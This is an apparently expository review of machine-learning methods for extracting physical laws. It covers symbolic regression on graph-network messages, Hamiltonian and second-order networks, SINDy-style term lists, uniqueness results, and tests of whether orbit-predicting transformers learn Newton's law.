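Cranmer and colleagues tested the role of message size by training four versions of the network. The standard version had 100 message components. The bottleneck version had as many components as the force, two or three. The L1 version had 100 components, but its training loss included a penalty proportional to the average absolute value of its message components. The KL version treated each component as a random quantity, and its loss included a penalty when that quantity's distribution differed from a standard bell curve.

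To compare messages with forces, they fitted each of the two or three most active message components as a linear combination of the true force components. An R² of 1 means a perfect match. The last column covers springs, charges, 1/r and 1/r², each in two and three dimensions.

| Network | Test loss, 2D springs | R² with true forces, 2D springs | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0 of 8 |
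| Bottleneck | 0.046 | 1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 penalty | 0.045 | 1.000 | 6 of 8 |
| KL penalty | 1.7 | 0.883 | 4 of 8 |

The first three networks predict the springs about equally well, but the main message components of the standard one are almost unrelated to the forces. A researcher therefore can't use prediction error to judge whether a network's messages represent the forces. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review, credits the method's success partly to the "inherent interpretability of vector messages as forces". The standard network shows that this interpretability is not inherent, although the review does mention that the messages need a constraint on their dimension.

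Optimists can take encouragement from how weak that constraint is. The bottleneck specifies only how many numbers describe a force, and nothing about how the force depends on distance, mass or charge, yet it was enough in all eight cases.

The L1 penalty requires even less prior knowledge, because nobody has to choose the number of components. But it failed twice, both times on charged particles, and neither failure was apparent from the test loss. In three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest loss, 0.94 against 0.99 for the bottleneck, even though the R² between its messages and the forces was 0.002. In two dimensions, the R² was 0.004.

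Cranmer and colleagues don't explain these failures, and they decline to generalise about when extraction will work. The penalty acts on the size of messages, so a network can lower it by shrinking all its messages and magnifying them again in the node function, without giving up any components. The penalty had the same weakness for springs and gravity, though, and it worked there.

The result also depends on the search program. In their summary, which they produced with PySR, Cranmer and colleagues count springs in three dimensions with the KL penalty as a success. Elsewhere they print a failed formula for the same case, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which does not depend on distance. Most of the formulas they print came from an older program, Eureqa.

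When the true force is unknown, a trained network can still be checked by testing it with more particles. In the 2019 experiments, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks on four or six bodies under a 1/r² force in three dimensions and then added more bodies. The loss rose sharply for networks with more than three message components, and much less for those with two or three. This is probably because a large message can carry the neighbour's properties, leaving the node function to compute the forces from the summed messages. That can work for a fixed number of bodies but fail when another is added.

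### A formula for dark matter

Recovering known laws from simulations shows that the method can work, but the researchers knew what to look for. Cranmer and colleagues also applied it to a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how dense a halo's surroundings are from the halos nearby. The quantity to predict is the overdensity δ, which is the local density minus the average density, divided by the average.

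They trained an L1 network on 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe. Only one of its 100 message components varied noticeably. The others had standard deviations at least a million times smaller, so the network had in effect chosen a single number as its message. Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ),  eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇),

where Mᵢ is the mass of halo i, rᵢⱼ is the distance between halos i and j, and the C's are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula that the researchers had designed by hand.

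They then repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, those with δ above 1. The search returned a formula of the same form. After refitting the constants to the remaining halos, they compared it with the network it came from:

| Model | Error on training halos | Error on halos with δ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

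The formula's error rose by only 10 per cent on the dense halos, while the network's more than doubled. This is good evidence for the formula, because neither its form nor its constants could have been adjusted to those halos. If it merely summarised the training data, there would be no particular reason to expect it to stay accurate outside that data.

The result doesn't show that the formula is the law. The test compared it only with the network, and many other formulas with seven constants might have done as well. Cranmer and colleagues don't report how their hand-designed formula performed on the dense halos, so any sensible formula might have produced the same gain. The held-out halos also came from the same simulation, with the same physics. The network was more accurate on the training halos, so either it had fitted noise or the formula leaves something out.

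The fitted constants also suggest a more modest reading of the formula. The exponent C₇ is about 20, large enough that the distance term acts almost as a cutoff. A neighbour at 80 per cent of a certain distance counts almost fully, while one at 120 per cent of it counts at about 2 per cent of its full weight. The sum is therefore close to the total mass within a fixed radius, which is also the main ingredient of the hand-designed formula. That radius may partly reflect the size of the region over which the overdensity was averaged. The formula also does not describe how anything changes over time.

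A formula also outperformed its network on real solar system data. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, without giving it their masses. The best formula for the network's messages was Newton's law of gravitation, and simulations using that formula were far more accurate than those using the network. This is the strongest evidence from real data, but the researchers knew which law to expect and had built Newton's second and third laws into the network.

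### What simplicity can settle

All these results depend on a preference for short formulas. Lemos and colleagues note that one could define complexity, accuracy and the score differently, and they don't claim that PySR finds a uniquely correct equation. They say its role is to produce a short list of candidates.

What counts as simple depends first on the operators that the researcher allows. One of the 2020 simulations had a force that vanishes when two particles are closer than 2 units, and the search recovered it as

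IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038.

It could do so because the list of operators included a conditional. The default list in Tan and colleagues' software has addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and exponential. With that list, the best answer would be a smooth approximation to the jump.

Hu and colleagues saw the same dependence in a rival method that picks terms from a fixed library. It did best when the library held exactly the true terms, and worse when the library included redundant terms, left out true ones or offered only basic operations.

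The choice of inputs has a similar effect. Cranmer and colleagues supplied the distance r as an input variable, so dividing by r added little complexity to a formula. Without r, the program would have had to build √(Δx² + Δy²) each time, and formulas that depend on distance would have looked much more complex.

Even with these choices made, the score can come close to a tie. For the 1/r² attraction in two dimensions, the published errors give a score of 0.435 to −142m₂Δy/r³ and 0.416 to

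(6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³,

although the longer formula has an error almost nine times smaller. Both have the right dependence on distance, so little hangs on the choice here. In a system with an unknown law, two formulas this close in score might disagree about something important.

A deeper limitation is that the rule discards small effects by design. In the table for the 1/r attraction, adding the constant −0.238 lowered the error by 10 per cent, and the rule rejected it. The rejection was correct because the simulated force has no such term, but a real effect of the same size, such as slight drag, would have scored just as low. Tan and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a readable equation. That is reasonable for many purposes, but finding out whether a small effect exists requires a different test.

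The score also measures agreement with the network, including the network's mistakes. Tan and colleagues show this by fitting formulas to a small language model's answers to arithmetic questions. For the addition of two three-digit numbers, the correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was among the candidates, but the rule selected a longer one, apparently because its extra terms describe the model's systematic errors.

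Choosing the simplest formula doesn't help when the simplest one that fits is wrong, as with the solitary wave, or when two laws are equally short, as in the linear systems where either of two constant variables could be driving a third. Preferring short formulas has worked so often in physics that it is reasonable to do so, but the preference is an assumption about the world and adds no information to the data.

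### Repeating the experiment in 2026

Tan and colleagues turned the method into a software package, SymTorch, which can run symbolic regression on any part of a network and replace that part with the resulting formula. The rest of the network can then continue training with the formula in place.

They repeated the particle experiment in two dimensions with four particles and added a fifth version of the network, which starts with 100 message components and gradually removes the ones that vary least. They present this as a bottleneck that doesn't require knowing the dimension of the force. But they also describe removing components until the number matches the system's dimension, which seems to require the same knowledge.

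They looked for the correct form of four forces in two message components each, making eight attempts per network. The bottleneck network and the new version succeeded in all eight, the L1 network in six, and the KL and standard networks in four each. They counted a formula as correct even if it contained only one of the two directions. For springs, both components of the standard network had the right form, but each contained only Δy.

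So the standard network's zero successes in the 2020 experiments were not an inevitable result of large messages. An unconstrained network sometimes has readable components, but not reliably. The KL results also varied. In 2020, the KL networks gave the correct law for 1/r but not for 1/r², while in 2026 they gave it for 1/r² but not for 1/r. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence about a type of network, and researchers would do better to repeat the training and the search several times.

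The bottleneck's perfect record in both studies is more persuasive. It is also consistent with the mathematical argument, which applies to the bottleneck but not to the standard network.

In another test, Tan and colleagues mixed the three variables of the Lorenz system into ten measured quantities. They trained a network to compress the ten back to three and predict their rates of change, then replaced the part that predicted these rates with formulas. The original network was more accurate on the training recording, but the formulas had a much lower average error over 200 new starting points and reproduced the two-lobed shape of the Lorenz attractor.

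The formulas differ from Lorenz's equations. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the coordinates, since the network could choose any linear combinations of the original variables, and partly to errors in the network. The coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because Lorenz's equations contain products of at most two variables, and a linear change of coordinates never raises that number. Two of the three formulas contain products of three variables, so they describe a different system that behaves similarly on the attractor.

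SymTorch also recovered formulas for a cooling rod, a vibrating string and a damped oscillator from ten measurements each. For the rod, it returned sin(3.144x)e^(−1.981t), very close to the exact answer. In these cases, though, the training penalised the network for violating the known differential equation, so each formula is a solution of a law that the researchers had supplied.

### Formulas for waves and fluids

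The difference between a solution and a law is critical when the law is unknown. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) applies symbolic distillation to partial differential equations. It treats the points of a 32 × 32 grid as objects in a graph, with messages of one or two components between nearby points. Adding up the messages averages out some of the noise, whereas estimating derivatives directly from noisy data magnifies it.

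Their first test was a standing wave under the wave equation ∂²u/∂t² = 0.5(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²). With 0.2 per cent noise, the method returned

u = sin(3.1416x) sin(3.1416y) cos(3.1416t),

which matches the simulated wave almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰. With no noise at all, the error was about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which suggests that the exact result owed something to luck in the search.

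The formula describes only this wave, as an ellipse describes one orbit. The search could return it because Chen and colleagues included position and time among the inputs. A competing method, PDE-Net 2.0, returned what amounts to ∂²u/∂t² ≈ −9.8u, in which each point oscillates independently of its neighbours. This is wrong as a law of waves, but it fits the data because the right-hand side of the wave equation equals −π²u, or about −9.87u, at every point of this wave.

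No method could have chosen between the two equations from this recording alone. A second wave with twice as many crests along x would have distinguished them. Under the wave equation, the second wave oscillates 1.58 times as fast as the first, while under the equation for independent oscillators, both have the same frequency.

The fluid test has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues used a pattern of vortices that keeps its shape while friction slows it down. With 0.1 per cent noise, their method found that the horizontal velocity is multiplied by 0.990056 at each step, apart from a small correction; the true factor is 0.990050. Someone who already knows the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, can use this factor to calculate a viscosity of 0.04997, close to the true value of 0.05. But a rule that multiplies every velocity by the same factor can't describe a fluid whose flow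 changes shape. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method captures the underlying laws of conservation and dissipation, but a test on one decaying pattern is not nearly enough to show that.

In their remaining test, a drifting and slowly spreading cloud, the method came closer to recovering the law. At 0.5 per cent noise, it found the correct ratio between the drift speeds in the two directions, but it added a growth term that the true equation lacks and left out the spreading. Its predictions were still more accurate than those of PDE-Net 2.0, so here too, lower prediction error did not mean that the equation was correct. Chen and colleagues also point out that very small messages may miss subtle interactions and that averaging over neighbours can blur sharp features such as shock waves.

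### When the formula is too long to read

Some systems may not have a short formula. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (Yao, Reuter and Xu, 2026) extended the approach to chemistry and materials, where a network predicts a single property of a molecule or crystal from its atoms and bonds. The method searches for a suitable graph network, then replaces each of its learned functions with formulas.

The most accurate set of formulas for the energy with which complex molecules stick to metal surfaces had 1,912 terms and an error of 0.23 electronvolts. A sparser version had 801 terms and an error of 0.27. The network's own error was 0.19 in cross-validation. The formulas are explicit, but a person can't learn much more from 801 terms than from a network's weights.

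Yao and colleagues therefore prune the formulas further, to a few combinations of features that a chemist can interpret. For one crystal used in solar cells, the remaining terms relate its light absorption to the most extreme bond lengths and angles. The researchers offer this relationship as a hypothesis to test. Each round of pruning makes the formula easier to understand but can make it a less accurate description of what the network computes.

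## Building the structure of the law into the architecture

Researchers can decide before training what each part of the network will stand for, instead of pruning a formula afterward. Many think this is the only reliable way to get a readable law, because training rewards accurate predictions and many arrangements of components predict equally well. Cranmer and colleagues' bottleneck is a mild example because it fixed only how many numbers a message contained, while most built-in structure specifies much more.

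### From symmetry to a fixed list of terms

The table lists six kinds of structure, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Structure | Ambiguity it removes | Ambiguity it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The law at mirrored or rotated copies of recorded states | The law at all other unrecorded states |
| Locality | Whether distant objects act directly | How effects divide between an object and its neighbours |
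| Separate self and pair terms | Where a term belongs, if objects differ in their number of neighbours | Where it belongs, if they don't |
| Conserved energy | Hidden friction or driving | Different energies that give the same recorded motion |
| Newton's laws of motion | Whether a component is a force or an acceleration | The force at unrecorded distances |
| Fixed list of terms | Every law outside the list | Combinations of listed terms that vanish on the data |

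The order is only rough. Newton's second law allows friction, for example, while energy conservation forbids it.

Building a symmetry into a network extends what it learns from measured states to the states that the symmetry relates to them. If friction is the same in both directions apart from its sign, measurements of forward motion also give the friction for backward motion. Rotational symmetry extends a recording of one arc of the unit circle to the whole circle, but not to circles of other radii. Imposing it therefore rules out neither the frictionless oscillator nor the one that always returns to the circle, since rotation leaves both laws unchanged.

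Locality matters because a graph network with three layers passes information along three links before it computes a rate. Take four objects that are all linked to one another. If we add up the states of the neighbours of an object's neighbours, we count the object itself three times and each of the others twice. The sum over direct neighbours is therefore

Σⱼ xⱼ = ½ (sum over neighbours' neighbours − 3xᵢ),

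and no data from this group can show whether influence travels along one link or two. A network with a single layer allows only the first answer.

### Matching a graph network to its equation

Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin tested how much such structure helps. Their network has separate terms for an object and its neighbours, lets only direct neighbours affect the object, and can multiply a function of one object's state by a function of another's. They compared it with five standard three-layer graph networks. They trained all the networks on 200 random states of ten objects, with about half the possible links present.

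The earlier heat-flow results, in which ResGatedGraphConv and ChebConv fitted the training data slightly better but did far worse on a new graph, come from this experiment. The researchers also retrained the five rivals with a single layer, which makes them local. The next table gives errors in per cent for all five simulated systems. "New states" lie between 0.5 and 1.5, whereas the training states lay between 0 and 1. For each test, the table shows only the rival that did best, which favours the rivals because the best one changes from test to test.

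| System | New states: their network | Best rival, three layers | Best rival, one layer | New graph: their network | Best rival, three layers | Best rival, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 6.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 24.3 | 31.9 |
| Protein interactions | 11.2 | 33.2 | 19.3 | 3.1 | 34.3 | 17.4 |
| Gene regulation (Michaelis–Menten) | 15.7 | 13.2 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 58.0 | 7.5 |
| Population growth | 28.8 | 53.8 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 32.3 | 8.6 |
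| Epidemic | 15.2 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 0.9 | 27.0 | 21.2 |

The matched network usually performs best, and its lead is largest on the new graph. On Michaelis–Menten dynamics with new states, ChebConv and a one-layer version of ResGatedGraphConv both perform better. On population growth, a one-layer GraphConv network with 121 weights performs slightly better on the new graph, though the difference is well within the spread of the errors.

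Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin write that cutting the rivals to one layer reduced their errors outside the training data in almost all cases, but their tables show a reduction in 33 of 50. On the new graph, the cut reduced errors in nine cases out of ten for GraphConv and ResGatedGraphConv, the two rivals that treat an object's own state separately. The error of these two networks often fell by more than half.

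How a network combines the effects of neighbours may matter just as much. The true equations add these effects up, so the total is larger for an object with more neighbours. In their standard forms, SAGEConv and GATConv average over neighbours instead, and ChebConv rescales by the number of neighbours. Objects in the new graph have about five times as many neighbours as those in the training graph. On the new graph, these three networks had errors above 56 per cent for every system, whether they had one layer or three.

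All these errors are in the total rate of change. The comparison therefore shows that structure helps a network generalise, but not that the components match the true L and Q, since small errors in the two could offset each other.

### Conserved energy and Newton's second law

For mechanical systems, the best-known built-in structure is conservation of energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to output a single number H for each position q and momentum p, and took the rates of change from Hamilton's equations. Along any trajectory,

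dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0,

so H stays constant whatever the weights are. When they trained an ordinary network on a mass and a frictionless spring, its trajectories spiralled inwards because of small errors. Those of the Hamiltonian network did not.

Building in Hamilton's equations excludes some of the laws that fit a recording of the unit circle. The equations preserve areas in the space of states, so they can't describe an oscillator that draws all nearby states towards the circle. But they can describe a system in which states go round larger circles in less time, using H = (x² + y²)²/4.

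Requiring dx/dt = y at every state, so that y is the velocity, excludes that law too. The energy must then be y²/2 plus some function of x, so the force can depend only on position. One lap of the circle passes through every position from −1 to 1. With both requirements, that lap therefore determines the force at all those positions, whatever the velocity.

Wetzel and colleagues describe Hamiltonian and related networks as ways to improve predictions. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, asked which part of the structure causes the improvement. They trained networks on simulated pendulums with several links or springs and made forecasts 20 times as long as the training recordings. Among networks with the same forecast error, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than ordinary neural ODEs.

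This is possible because a Hamiltonian network conserves its own learned energy, which can differ from the true energy. The data constrain only the slopes of the energy, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in value. Gruver and colleagues also penalised ordinary networks for departing from Hamiltonian structure, but this gave almost no benefit.

Second-order structure helped most. It sets the rate of change of position equal to the velocity, so the network learns only the acceleration. With this one change, neural ODEs matched Hamiltonian networks on many of the systems. Hamiltonian networks still did better mainly on systems described by angles, where the energy is a much simpler function than the acceleration and so easier to learn.

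Second-order structure is a weaker assumption than Hamiltonian structure, and it also holds for systems with friction and motors. Gruver and colleagues tested networks on simulated robots that touch the ground and drive their own joints. Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary neural ODEs on every system, and second-order networks did best. So the weaker assumption accounted for most of the benefit.

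A search for simple models can even produce energy conservation without anyone requiring it. Desai and Strachan (2020), in *Parsimonious neural networks learn interpretable physical laws*, trained networks to predict the position and velocity of a particle one time step ahead. A genetic algorithm chose among about 10²¹ possible networks, with a preference for linear functions and for weights with simple fixed values. Apart from errors of about 0.03 per cent in some coefficients, the best network computed

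x(t + Δt) = x + vΔt + F(x + vΔt/2) Δt²/2m,
v(t + Δt) = v + F(x + vΔt/2) Δt/m,

where F is the force and m is the mass. Physicists know this as the position Verlet method. They value it because it works equally well backwards in time and keeps the energy nearly constant over long simulations. Some more complex networks had lower prediction errors but were not reversible and conserved energy less well.

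This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity can partly replace built-in laws. But Desai and Strachan also helped the search by supplying a separately trained network for the force and including Δt and Δt/2 among the permitted weights. The search discovered how a force changes motion, starting from quantities that a physicist would have chosen. An ordinary network with the same force component did poorly, so the preference for simplicity clearly contributed.

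### Structure that makes the answer unique

These experiments do not prove that the right structure leaves only one answer, but Shumaylov and colleagues prove it for some systems with a known conservation law. If a system has a conserved quantity that is not known, no finite number of trajectories can determine an analytic law.

The theorem considers only laws that obey the known conservation law and whose Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the rates, is symmetric or skew-symmetric. A matrix is skew-symmetric if swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Roughly, the recording must also contain a point where the conservation law restricts the rates in every direction except along the recorded states.

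If two candidate laws agree on the recording, their difference is zero there and can grow only away from it. The conservation law forces any such growth to point along the recorded states. But a symmetric or skew-symmetric matrix that gives zero for movement in some direction can't produce any output in that direction, so the difference can't start to grow.

The paper's example is the harmonic oscillator, which conserves x² + y². Any one trajectory away from the origin determines its law among those with skew-symmetric Jacobians. This is less impressive than it sounds. Skew-symmetry means that dx/dt depends only on y, that dy/dt depends only on x, and that their slopes are always opposite. Both slopes must then be constant, so every candidate has the form

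dx/dt = a + by,  dy/dt = c − bx.

A short arc of the circle determines a, b and c, and the conservation law isn't needed.

The system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = 0 conserves y, but knowing this isn't enough to recover the law from a recording that starts at (1, 0). The law dx/dt = −x + y, dy/dt = 0 also conserves y, and it fits the same recording because y stays at 0. Requiring the Jacobian to be symmetric excludes this second law, since dx/dt can't depend on y when dy/dt doesn't depend on x. The recording then gives dx/dt for every x between 0 and 1, which determines the law everywhere if it is analytic. Jacobians are symmetric when the rates are the slopes of a single function, as with a ball rolling through thick syrup, but we have to know that the system is of this kind before we can impose the requirement.

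Gonzalez proves uniqueness for models built from curves of one variable, each with its own small network. Two of the four families are

ẍ + f₁(ẋ) + f₂(x) = F(t)  (friction depends on velocity),
ẍ + f₁(x)ẋ + f₂(x) = F(t)  (the strength of friction depends on position).

If two pairs of curves in the second family both fit the data, their differences satisfy δ₁(x)ẋ + δ₂(x) = 0 at every recorded state. When the system passes through the same position at two different velocities, both differences must be zero at that position, so the curves are unique there. The first family is the oscillator model described earlier. If position and velocity vary independently, its curves are unique except that a constant can be moved from one to the other. Requiring f₂(0) = 0 fixes the constant. Gonzalez has similar proofs for systems without the ẍ term and for two coupled oscillators, provided the two oscillators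 do not move in step.

Independence is a stronger condition than it may seem. Gonzalez explains it by saying that velocity isn't a single-valued function of position. That is true of one lap of the unit circle, where almost every position occurs with two velocities. Yet with no external force, the curves

f₁(ẋ) = c(ẋ² − 1),  f₂(x) = x + cx²

fit the lap for any value of c, because the extra terms add up to c(x² + ẋ² − 1). The proof really needs states that fill an area, as those of a chaotic driven oscillator do. For a single lap, requiring friction to be an odd function of velocity would also work, since ẋ² is even.

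The second family needs only two velocities at each position, so one lap determines its curves between −1 and 1. But both families fit the lap, so the data don't show which to use.

When the data are noisy, training runs on the same data can agree on inaccurate curves. Gonzalez trained 100 pairs of networks on one recording of a chaotic oscillator, with noise equal to 10 per cent of the variation in the driving force. The learned curves were almost identical, and all had the same false ripples. Because the best fit was unique, every run converged on it, and it included some of the noise. When each run had its own noise, the ripples averaged out.

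Further structure reduced the effect of noise. Requiring both curves to be odd cut the error in the friction curve by 58 per cent, and fitting formulas to the curves afterwards brought the total reduction to 84 per cent. Someone who already knew the formulas and fitted only their constants would have cut the error by 90 per cent. Gonzalez argues that odd curves help because they can't fit the even half of the noise. This explains only part of the gain, since halving the power of the noise lowers the typical error by 29 per cent.

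### Gravitation from the solar system

Lemos and colleagues built much stronger structure into the solar-system network from which they recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Their data covered 31 bodies, including every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. The network learned one function for the force between two bodies, along with the bodies' masses. They assumed the following:

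- Every pair of bodies interacts, and the forces on a body add up.
- The same function gives every force. Its only inputs are the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body.
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its number, as in Newton's second law.
- The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, as in Newton's third law.
- Physics is the same in every direction. They encouraged this by rotating the training data at random.
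- The Sun's number is 1.

They also gave the network the logarithm of the distance, which made it easier to learn forces of very different sizes. For the formula search, they supplied the distance as an extra input and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Newton's laws allow the adjustable numbers to be masses. If we doubled Jupiter's number and every force on Jupiter, its acceleration would stay the same. But by the third law, Jupiter's force on every other body would also double, so their numbers would have to double to keep their accelerations the same. We could therefore only rescale all the numbers together, and fixing the Sun's number at 1 prevents that.

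Rotational symmetry determines the line along which the force acts. Rotating the system about the line between two bodies leaves their displacement unchanged, so it must also leave the force unchanged. This is possible only if the force points along that line. The network therefore only had to learn how the strength of the force depends on the two masses and the distance between the bodies.

The network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2 per cent on the three years of data held back from training. The formula search then picked out Newton's law from over 100 million candidates. The learned masses were wrong by 9.1 per cent on average, but this error fell to 1.6 per cent when Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again.

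The remaining errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so only its pull on other bodies can reveal it. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and their masses are hard to determine from these data.

Lemos and colleagues describe the positions as real observations, which is a little misleading. The positions come from NASA's HORIZONS service, which supplies positions calculated from a gravitational model fitted to observations. The data therefore already followed the law that the method was meant to find, and were much cleaner than telescope measurements. The study does show that the method can cope with unknown masses and with forces of very different sizes.

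### Choosing terms from a fixed list

The strongest structure is a list of permitted terms, as in SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. SINDy fits a weight to each term, discards the terms with small weights, and fits the rest again, repeating until no more terms are discarded. The list reduces the unknown function to a small set of unknown weights. If the list is right and the data determine the weights, the data also determine the law at every state, including states far from the data.

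Gao and Yan (2022), in *Autonomous inference of complex network dynamics from incomplete and noisy data*, applied the idea to objects on a graph, with one list of functions for self-terms and another for interactions. The lists had about 25 functions in total when each object's state was one number, and about 140 when it was three. In simulations of two kinds of neuron, the method recovered the right terms, with coefficients within 3 per cent of the true ones. It also tolerated graphs with 30 per cent of their links missing. When the objects move in perfect step, though, the method fails whatever functions are listed, because a neighbour's state is always the same as the object's own.

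Gao and Yan also tested a list they knew to be wrong, by deleting the true interaction functions for a gene-regulation model and one of the neuron models. The method built the interaction from the remaining functions, and the resulting trajectories stayed close to the true ones. They present this as a strength, which it is for forecasting, but it is a serious problem for reading the law because the equation was explicit and predicted well even though its interaction term had to be wrong. Gallo and colleagues' test without the true terms had a similar result on some recordings of a small cycle.

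Their equation for the early spread of H1N1 flu between countries may have the same problem:

dxᵢ/dt = 0.074xᵢ + 7.13 Σⱼ Âᵢⱼ / (1 + e^(−(xⱼ − xᵢ))).

Here xᵢ is the number of cases in country i, and Âᵢⱼ measures air travel from j to i. Gao and Yan suggest that the interaction levels off because people travel less when the risk of infection is high. But if no country has any cases, the exponential equals 1, and the equation still predicts new cases wherever there are flights. A country with 1,000 more cases than its neighbour has practically the same effect as one with 10 more. The same form matched the early spread of SARS and COVID-19, with separate constants for each country, so it is a useful summary of the data, but it is hard to accept as a law of contagion.

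### When the structure is wrong

A model can return only laws that its structure permits, and this was a problem long before neural networks. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's law predicted. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for the difference. The formula was simple and fitted Mercury, but it was wrong. The explanation was general relativity, which wasn't among the laws Hall considered. Lemos and colleagues' network couldn't have represented it either, because its force function doesn't take velocities as input.

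Networks make this worse because they are flexible enough to fit the data even when an assumption built into them is false. Suppose someone records a damped oscillator as it spirals inwards and fits a Hamiltonian network, which allows no friction. The spiral never crosses itself, so there is an energy function that is constant along it and has the right slope across it to reproduce the recorded motion. The network therefore fits the data perfectly, although this energy is fictitious. The energy has the same value on successive turns and slopes the same way at each, so somewhere between them it must slope the other way. If the oscillator started there, the fitted law would make it go round backwards.

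Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian networks fitted pendulum chains with drag poorly, but elsewhere in the same paper they say that such networks fit pendulums with drag "with little difficulty". Researchers therefore can't rely on a poor fit to reveal that the structure they built in is wrong for the system.

Sometimes the fit suggests that the assumed structure is wrong, because an error remains even when the noise is small. In Gonzalez's stick–slip system, friction jumps by 1.6 newtons as the velocity changes sign. Polynomials can't represent a jump, and the error in the fitted friction curve never fell below about 0.2 newtons, however clean the data.

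Gonzalez also proposes fitting the same structure to recordings with different starting states or driving forces. If the structure is right, the fitted curves should agree. Suppose the true friction is x²ẋ, which depends on position as well as velocity, but the model allows only f₁(ẋ). If position and velocity vary independently, the best fit is a straight line, as it would be for ordinary friction, with a slope equal to the average of x². But if the oscillator swings twice as far, the slope becomes four times as large, which shows that the curve isn't a property of the system. Astronomers rejected Hall's exponent in much the same way, after Ernest Brown showed in 1903 that it didn't fit the Moon's motion.

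This is a good test, but it depends on how the recordings differ. For example, if a model gives the wrong interaction for heat flow on a ring, every further recording on the ring will agree with it. Gonzalez's main experiments also don't show how often the test would catch a wrong structure, because the fitted family was known to be correct.

Defenders of built-in structure can also cite Lemos and colleagues, who argue, surely rightly, that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some constraints. Even a general-purpose network has assumptions, such as its preference for slowly varying functions, and these are harder to see and criticise than an explicit assumption such as Newton's third law. This is a reason to state one's assumptions, but it doesn't justify choosing strong ones.

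When a weaker structure works about as well as a stronger one, it has the advantage of leaving more to be tested. If researchers build in only second-order structure, they can check whether the learned acceleration depends on velocity. If it doesn't, they have some evidence that the system is frictionless. If they had built in energy conservation, the learned model would have been frictionless whether or not the system was.

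## Whether transformers that predict orbits contain Newton's law

The graph network that recovered gravitation from the solar system had Newton's second and third laws built in, but a transformer does not. It predicts the next symbol, or token, in a sequence and can draw on all the earlier ones. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on orbits and concluded that it had not learned Newton's law. Liu and colleagues replied in February 2026 that a few design choices had caused the failure, and that forces appear inside the network when those choices change.

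### A transformer trained on solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions of the bodies in a plane, either every week or every six months, and wrote them as one sequence per system. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on about 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

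On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues wanted to find out whether the network's predictions rested on the quantities in Newton's laws. For one planet and its star, these are the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity, which make six numbers in a plane. If a network represents orbits by these numbers, it should be quick to learn other functions of them. The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

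1. Choose a random linear function of the six numbers, and calculate its value at one moment in each of 100 orbits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 examples, which means continuing its training on the new task. The copy receives the orbits but not the six numbers.
3. Repeat this for 100 different datasets, and run all 100 copies on the same held-out orbits.
4. For each pair of held-out inputs, measure how close the copies' predictions for the two are.
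5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the six numbers directly, and compare the results.

If m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, the closeness of two inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))².

The oracle gives nearly the same value to two inputs in nearly the same state, whatever the function. A transformer that extrapolates from the state should do the same, so a plot of how close its values are for each pair of inputs against how close the oracle's are should follow a 45-degree line. The actual plot was far from that line. The copies often gave similar values to orbits in very different states, and different values to orbits in almost the same state.

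Because the probe compares only outputs, its result doesn't depend on how the network stores the state. Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version, in which fine-tuning included two values from every test orbit. The transformer in this version had trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The results were still poor.

### Asking the network for forces

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded positions. Its predictions for the other positions were poor, and many of the predicted forces pointed the wrong way. An oracle that averaged the known forces from the two most similar states did well.

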